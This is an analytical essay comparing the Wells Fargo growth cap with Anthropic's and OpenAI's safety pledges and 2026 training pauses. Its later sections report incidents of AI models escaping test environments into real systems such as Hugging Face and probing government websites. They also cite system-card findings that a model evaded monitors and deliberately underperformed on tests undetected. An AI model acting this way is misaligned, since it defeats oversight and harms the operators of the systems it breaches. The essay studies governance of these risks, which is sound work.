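Wells Fargo responded to the commercial pressure mostly by trying to get the cap lifted. On the night of the order, the chief executive, Tim Sloan, told analysts that the bank might satisfy the Fed by 30 September 2018. In May, he moved the date to the first part of 2019, and in January 2019 he moved it to the end of that year at the earliest. Sloan stepped down in March 2019, and the bank soon stopped giving dates.

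*The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report written from internal records by the Democratic majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee, describes how this hurry affected the work. The bank had asked for the September deadline. Its board wanted the reforms in place by 31 July, although the bank's internal audit function warned that this left too little time to check whether they worked. The Fed rejected the first plans in May 2018 because they were too incomplete to evaluate. The bank sent new ones in October, after two extensions. The Fed rejected those in March 2019, citing errors and "illogical timeframes", and warned that a third failure could lead to further action.

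After the first rejection, Ted Craver, a director, wondered whether the bank had "rushed the job in our zeal to clear this hurdle quickly". In June 2018, Sloan wrote to the Fed that the bank needed an extension to prepare a robust response. But he told senior directors in a private email that the team could meet the deadline, and that asking for more time would help persuade the Fed that the bank cared about more than the cap. In April 2019, the chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, passed on a warning that staff were cutting corners on work the order required.

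Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wanted tougher rules for large banks, which gave them a reason to stress these failings. But *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), by the committee's Republicans, also described incomplete plans and missed deadlines, and found the bank no closer to complying when Sloan left than when his team took over in 2016. Wells Fargo would probably have declared its reforms finished in 2018 if it had been allowed to judge them itself.

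### Release in 2025

Scharf's team submitted a new plan in 2020. The bank hired thousands of people to oversee risk and checked thousands of procedures for gaps. One branch manager, for example, had found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a closet, because the bank had no adequate system for making sure staff processed them promptly. The terms of the order also caused delay, because the bank and the Fed took months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" the plans. The outside review reached the Fed in 2024.

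The Fed's board removed the cap on 30 May 2025 and announced the decision on 3 June. Its *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* found that the bank had complied with the part of the 2018 order that contained the cap and its exit conditions. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had reviewed the bank's repairs and the outside assessments, and had done its own assessment of the bank's governance and risk management. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 2026. By then, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), a second outside review was complete and the bank had shown that its improvements worked.

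Senator Warren had argued against even holding a vote on lifting the cap, citing the bank's five violations of money-laundering rules in ten years. The timing also raised suspicion, because many people expected the new Trump administration to ease bank regulation. Outsiders can't settle whether the decision was justified, since the Fed keeps most of its supervisory findings confidential. But Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, supported the decision, crediting focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and said all three had to continue. Barr had resigned as vice chair for supervision to avoid a clash with the administration, so his support is reasonable evidence that the decision was more than a political favour.

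Wells Fargo grew quickly after the Federal Reserve lifted the cap. Its assets reached $2.15 trillion at the end of 2025, and in the last quarter of that year they grew faster than those of any other US global systemically important bank (G-SIB), according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*. This suggests that the cap had been limiting the bank's growth.

### Why the cap held

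The limit left little room for argument about whether Wells Fargo was complying. The California board had to estimate river flows and work out who held which water rights, but the Fed could read the bank's total assets from a form it already received. To hide a breach, the bank would have had to falsify its main accounts, which investors and other regulators also use.

The order set no fine for exceeding the cap, but it let the Fed impose further restrictions if progress was too slow. A bank also needs a charter to do business, and Representative Maxine Waters had already called for regulators to revoke Wells Fargo's. Regulators were unlikely to do that to a bank of this size, but they had milder options, such as removing its executives and directors. Less than three weeks after the order, the bank's chair, Elizabeth Duke, wrote that the company's credibility and "perhaps even viability"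 depended on getting out of its consent orders. Under the simple test of when stopping pays, the bank had reason to comply, because a breach was almost certain to be detected and could have cost far more than the profit from growing.

The Fed was also under little pressure to lift the cap quickly. Wells Fargo's customers kept their accounts and could still borrow, so the public had little reason to demand that the cap end. Todd Phillips, a former lawyer at another bank regulator, told American Banker that keeping it in place used no federal resources. The Fed did not face a formula shortage, as the FDA did, or the continuing pollution that leads the EPA to settle for less, so its threat to keep the cap indefinitely was much more believable than theirs.

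Other banks noticed the cap on Wells Fargo. In October 2024, the head of Citigroup gave a vague answer when an analyst asked whether the bank was under a secret cap. Levitt reported that Citigroup's shares had fallen 5 percent by the time it issued a clear denial.

### A limit on growth only

The cap was easier to sustain partly because it required less than a full halt. The Federal Reserve stressed that Wells Fargo did not have to stop any current activity, including taking deposits and making consumer loans. The bank's preliminary profit for the first quarter of 2018 was $5.9 billion, before any further charge for a $1 billion settlement it was negotiating with two other regulators. Its compliance is therefore weaker evidence that an operator would comply if it had to shut down its main source of income.

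Customers also remained exposed to the bank's faults while it fixed them. In September 2021 regulators fined the bank $250 million and cited continuing problems in its mortgage business. In December 2022 it agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director, complained that new products and other efforts to raise profits had delayed reform. The cap limited the bank's size, but the bank could still launch credit cards and expand its investment banking.

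Critics disagreed about what should have happened instead. Greg Baer, who led a trade group for large banks, asked how stopping Wells Fargo from opening branches made it safer, and wanted the Fed to explain where the bank stood or lift the cap. Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, a consumer advocacy group, thought regulators should consider breaking the bank up after five years without a solution. David Zaring, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that good risk management is a matter of opinion and that the Fed had been far too secretive about its demands. The complaint about secrecy is fair because, although the cap was public, only the Fed and the bank knew how close the bank was to having it lifted.

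## Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic wrote this promise itself and could rewrite it with its board's approval, whereas only the Federal Reserve could release Wells Fargo from its growth cap. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, before any model had required a pause, and adopted narrower commitments that depend on what its competitors do. In November 2026 it delayed training by at least six weeks, although its policy did not require a delay.

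### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) called it "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would "evolve over time". It covered only catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what later models would need. The policy therefore did not specify in advance what would end a pause at the higher levels, where the safeguards would be hardest to build.

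In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. Solving the safety problem would end the pause, which gave the company a commercial reason to solve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, was more direct, calling "our commitment to pause the scaling" perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

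Anthropic assured business customers that the policy would not disrupt the products they already used. Like the Wells Fargo cap, a pause would have limited growth without cutting off current income. But an AI developer's customers may leave within months if a rival releases a better model, whereas a bank's deposits remain for years.

The 2023 policy also promised that Anthropic would manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. This was sensible, because a company that needs its next model to pay its bills has little choice but to keep training when its policy requires a pause. However, the policy set no figure for reserves, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic was keeping the promise. The policy made a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

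### Amendments before the first real test

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect in October 2024 and kept the pledge. It described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm, unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But the company changed several triggers and tests. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards under the first version, but only more testing under the second.

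Anthropic also reported on its policy page where it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished its latest tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin. These lapses were small, and few operators in the earlier cases reported their own, but Anthropic responded to two of the lapses by loosening the rules it had missed. The new version doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin, which the company said current science could not support.

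A footnote in the 2024 version added a broader escape clause. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, provided it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In March 2025 the company also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

The ASL-3 safeguards were due in May 2025. On 14 May, Anthropic changed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Anthropic said its main worry was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded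 model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

That may be right, but Anthropic lowered the requirement in May 2025, the same month it had to meet it. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards that month and did not have to pause. We can't tell whether it could have met the earlier requirement in time, so this was a poor test of whether it would have paused.

To meet a standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. In its review, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing staff to develop the classifiers and judged the cost to the company reasonable. This is evidence that the policy could produce safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

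### Why Anthropic withdrew the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It divides safeguards into those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do and more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry. The policy states of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also drops the promise to keep finances ready for a pause.

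Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge in anticipation of a problem.

Anthropic gave further reasons in the announcement. It had expected a model crossing a threshold to be a clear signal that could persuade governments and other companies to act, but in practice the signal was unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available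 by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules.

The higher safety levels also looked impossible for a single company to reach. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. It openly withdrew the promise instead, which was better than keeping it in name only.

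On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risk of misaligned models, which is much less than a pause. But the company could see that its triggers were getting closer, which is when the theory of time inconsistency predicts that an operator will want new terms.

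### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place, then explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and discusses how its conclusions could be wrong. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the directors, must also approve it.

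The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which the policy says are not hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it. The early record is good. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule.

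An outside reviewer must examine a risk report only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop the company from going ahead with a model. They are more independent than Abbott's expert, but Abbott's auditor reports to a regulator that can close the plant.

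An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the pause. It requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
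- **All close competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Suppose two rivals are each three months behind Anthropic, and only one has good safeguards. Anthropic's lead is too small to require a delay, and the careless rival frees it from having to match the careful one, so it may carry on. The commitment therefore applies when a delay would harm Anthropic least, and lapses in a close race with a careless competitor. This follows from the company's view that stopping alone achieves little, but it leaves almost nothing to hold the company back when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic also judges whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often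 lack the information to do so.

The chief executive and the responsible official propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Alcoa, by contrast, needed a court's permission to change its deadlines.

### A threshold that did not require a halt

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026:

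| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automating AI research, and that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the trust request outside reviews and gives it the power to approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold again, sends fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, and requires public notice of redactions |

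None of them restored the unilateral pause. The most important changes concern the threshold for automating AI research, because crossing it makes a model "highly capable" and triggers the appendix on competitors. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI is dramatically speeding up progress in AI.

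"Dramatically" means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, and that automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision also excluded cases in which progress would have slowed without AI's help and AI merely keeps it steady, even if AI is contributing a great deal.

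Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 depended on how people chose the baseline and interpreted the trend, so it did not settle the question as it would have for a benzene limit.

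On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The policy page's latest dated entry was still the August risk report, which suggests that version 3.4 remained in force. Relying on a forecast was the cautious choice, because waiting for the measurements could have delayed the decision until after the acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted some of the forecasts, so the public could not check the reasoning.

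Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything, though it might have under the older policy. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, along with the pledge not to train or deploy without the required safeguards, and Anthropic had since concluded that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without help from others. The old text might still not have forced a pause, because the company never fully defined those safeguards and the footnote about competitors might have let it lower them. But the possibility that it would have is the best reason to think the February rewrite made a practical difference.

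### Whether the pledge was binding

Anthropic and Karnofsky, who has since joined the company, argue that pausing achieves little if rivals continue and that the policy was meant to lead to regulation. Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had presented the pledge as binding. The wording used at the time partly supports both accounts.

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it hoped the system would become a standard across the leading developers and start a "race to the top". In his 2024 primer on if-then commitments, Karnofsky predicted that they would need regulation behind them, and accepted that early ones might contain escape clauses. Anthropic's plan had some success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks.

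Anthropic hoped other developers would follow, but apart from the emergency exception, its promise to pause did not depend on them. Its 2023 statement described the policy as something it was "unilaterally adopting", and said it would pause or delay "whenever" its ability to scale outran its safety procedures. The 2026 policy confirms this reading by stating that the previous version applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is a little too strong given the 2024 footnote, but a reader of the main text would have understood that Anthropic intended to pause on its own.

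The critics' case is weaker if "binding" means that someone could enforce the pledge. No court or regulator could do so, and Anthropic's board could change the policy, which the company called a commitment that would evolve. A careful reader in 2023 should have expected amendments, though probably more to the thresholds and tests than to the pause itself, which the company had singled out as the policy's most notable feature.

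Anthropic had also anticipated competition. In its 2026 review, it wrote that it had known from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. Under the *Rufo* standard, that foresight would have made it hard to persuade a court to change the terms, but Anthropic had to persuade only its own board.

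Withdrawing the pledge did not obviously hurt Anthropic's business. Nine months later, the company completed the largest initial public offering on record and raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This suggests that damage to its reputation, the only real sanction for breaking or abandoning the promise, was small compared with what the company stood to gain. It does not prove that reputation doesn't matter, because demand for Anthropic's models may have outweighed any loss of trust.

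### Two voluntary pauses in 2026

Anthropic twice slowed its own work after it dropped the pledge. The first slowdown followed a series of security failures. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were being tested without their usual safeguards, and an outside tester's faulty setup had let them reach the internet. Days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

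Anthropic suspended some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had stopped using higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models. By 1 September most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained off limits until staff reviewed them or improved monitoring. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and reassigned teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

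These measures had clear causes and at least some exit conditions, but Anthropic chose them after the incidents. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed such pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

The second slowdown was proactive. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures:

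- Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make future models more capable.

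Existing products stayed available, unlike the two models that the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw in June. Amodei said the pretraining delay was meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

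No published trigger required the delay. Version 3.4 says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover, but that leaves the decision to the company. Amodei said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he did not say how it would judge that progress.

The episode is therefore evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up speed for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would keep a promise to stop, because a company that chooses when to stop can pick a time when stopping does little harm to its business. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that safe AI is possible and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is also a conditional promise, but it depends on a change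 in the company's own beliefs.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that shareholders did not expect the delay to do serious damage. However, a single day's trading in a newly listed company is hard to interpret, and other news may have moved the price. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally, so the announcement may have had some value as reassurance.

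### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Amodei compared the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, whereas Lifland estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive. His group estimates that each week of delay postpones the danger by less than half a day, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime and better methods can make up for much of the lost time when pretraining starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and any forecast of this kind is very uncertain. The group also wants a much longer pause,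 so it has a reason to stress how little six weeks achieves. But even if the delay were several times more effective than the group estimates, it would postpone the danger by only a week or two.

The 14-day wait could matter more, since it would apply to each new model. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates are also medians, and they assume that a temporary experiment becomes permanent.

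### Whether anyone outside can check

When Anthropic announced the delay, a commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether outsiders could tell it apart from an ordinary gap between training runs. The commenter, writing below StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Anthropic does not publish a training schedule, so only it knew when it had originally intended to start the next run.

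Another commenter answered that someone would probably blow the whistle if the company used the delay as cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, because it is hard to fake moving more than 100 people to other work in front of one's own staff. A third pointed out that the reassignments were themselves costly. None of this would show whether the company would have begun in November without its safety concerns, since employees can see that a training run has not started without knowing why.

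Regulators could check Wells Fargo's compliance by comparing its total assets, reported on a form they already collected, with a fixed ceiling. An equivalent check on a training delay would require a planned start date recorded in advance and an independent observer who could see what Anthropic's computers were doing in the meantime. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They might be able to confirm whether pretraining has begun, if their access extends to training schedules and Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

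## OpenAI's training halts of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its AI training twice in 2026. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally, but OpenAI still had a written rule requiring it to stop developing a model that became too dangerous. In August, its Astra model seemed to be reaching that point. OpenAI stopped part of the work, declared its safeguards sufficient within four weeks, and released the model. In late September, it stopped training again after problems with its AI agents, then dropped the model it had planned to release next.

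### The rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. Once a model reaches the lower one, "High", OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. Once a model reaches the upper one, "Critical", OpenAI needs adequate safeguards even during development.

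A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this is a weak condition, because the halt ends once OpenAI has written down which safeguards it needs. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. But the framework lists detailed security controls only for the High level, so outsiders could not know in advance what would allow work on a Critical model to continue. Anthropic's first policy had the same gap at its higher levels.

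The framework also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main statements on Astra.

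An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's recommendation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same process. So, unless the board steps in, one person can decide whether a model has reached the threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to change the framework.

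### Whether the text changed in 2026

In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It appears not to have done so. When it rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it used the 2025 definition almost word for word.

OpenAI was by then revising the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. By the next day, OpenAI's safety page featured a new post about slowing development instead of the 2025 framework, according to a comparison of page versions by ConductAtlas (2026). Anthropic had also rewritten its policy as it approached its triggers, but OpenAI at least kept its halt rule while the rule mattered.

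In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical as its top tier for cyberattacks. Its section on mitigations bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is too high, but does not repeat the instruction to halt development. The duty to halt therefore seems to rest on the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

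### Five separate stops

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, and over the summer its agents also went beyond their instructions on federal government websites. News reports often describe one pause in August and another in September, but OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times:

| What stopped | When | Apparent cause |
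|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident, with work resuming case by case | The incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks after the July incident | The incident |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August | The incident and Astra's test results |
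| Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August, with much of it still on hold on 18 August | Astra's test results |
| Training of the latest models | From 25 September, with no end date given | The incidents on government websites |

The written trigger took effect on the night of 6 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, said that because of recent tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

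OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Other research and work on products for customers also continued, according to Fortune (2026).

### When the two-week pause took place

Sources disagree about the date of this pause. OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), places it after the Hugging Face incident, as does Fortune. B360 Nepal reported that training had already resumed under tighter controls when OpenAI announced the pause. But *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in Time on 18 August, treats the pause as still in force, and the technology site tbreak also treated the two-week pause as ongoing. The largest run was still on hold, which probably caused some of the confusion. SmarterX,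 an AI news and training company, linked the paused training to both the incident and Astra's test results.

On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense and the hold on the largest run in the present tense, which supports the earlier date. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun by about 4 August, at least two days before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. The written trigger therefore cannot have caused it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. That may be true of the measures as a whole, but the breach is the only plausible cause of this pause.

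OpenAI has not published the exact dates. TechSpot complained at the time that the company had never said when the slowdown began or when it would return to its normal pace.

### How far the rule stopped work on Astra

The slowdown that began on 7 August is the clearest case in which an AI developer's written trigger led it to stop something. OpenAI acted before it was sure the model had reached the threshold, much as Karnofsky had suggested in recommending a buffer. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) quoted the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak as "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" and asked whether the caution had come too late, given the incidents of the previous weeks.

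However, OpenAI did not fully "halt further development", because it kept training and testing Astra wherever the work met the new controls. The framework can reasonably be read to allow this for two reasons. Astra did not yet have a Critical rating, so the duty to halt may not have begun. OpenAI had also arguably specified the safeguards it needed when it set stricter controls, which would have ended the halt immediately. Read this way, a rule that sounds absolute becomes a requirement to improve security while work continues.

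The strict duty to halt never clearly applied, because OpenAI never publicly rated a model Critical while also considering its safeguards inadequate. OpenAI restarted its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. It did not announce that Astra had met the Critical threshold until 1 September, and it declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same post.

There may be an innocent explanation, since OpenAI needed time to test the model and applied its strictest controls to Astra in the meantime. But a developer that decides when to announce a rating can also wait until it is ready to meet the rating's requirements.

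Outside evidence supports the rating. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It still considered the result evidence for a Critical rating. The report came three months after the release, too late to influence the decision to restart.

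### Who decided that the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the condition for ending its halt. In *Path to Astra*, it compared Astra with its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that used tricks to bypass a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, and Sol refused 59 percent. In another test, designed to tempt models to attack the systems around them when a task was too hard, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none.

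These are large improvements, but the framework sets no passing score to compare them with. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve forbidden requests, so the case for release depended on other protections, including programs that monitor the model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, shows that those protections have limits too. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, which matters for a rule triggered by test results. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests where it told the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Six days after the release, the company added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove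 a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence that weakens its own case. It also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but its framework gives such testers no power to delay a restart or a release. Wells Fargo, by contrast, could not grow again until the Federal Reserve had examined its repairs and agreed in writing.

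The company's new monitoring system contains a smaller halt rule that is better designed because it has a deadline and treats doubt as a reason to stop. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the main framework, OpenAI responded to doubt by pausing only some of the work. The new rule's weakness is that the people who must stop a run work for the company that wants it finished, and outsiders can't see how often they stop one.

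### The September halt

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. On 25 September it disclosed that it was reviewing the incidents on government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED.

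The company did not tie this halt to a capability threshold, and it said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition for resuming is even vaguer than the framework's, because it depends on the company's confidence and does not identify the safeguards.

OpenAI kept selling and launching products during the halt. On 29 September, four days in, it added a description of dots, a new product, to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra. Like the cap on Wells Fargo, the halt restricted future growth but not current income. There is a case for treating training and products differently, since OpenAI considered Astra its best-behaved model and had added monitoring to the public version.

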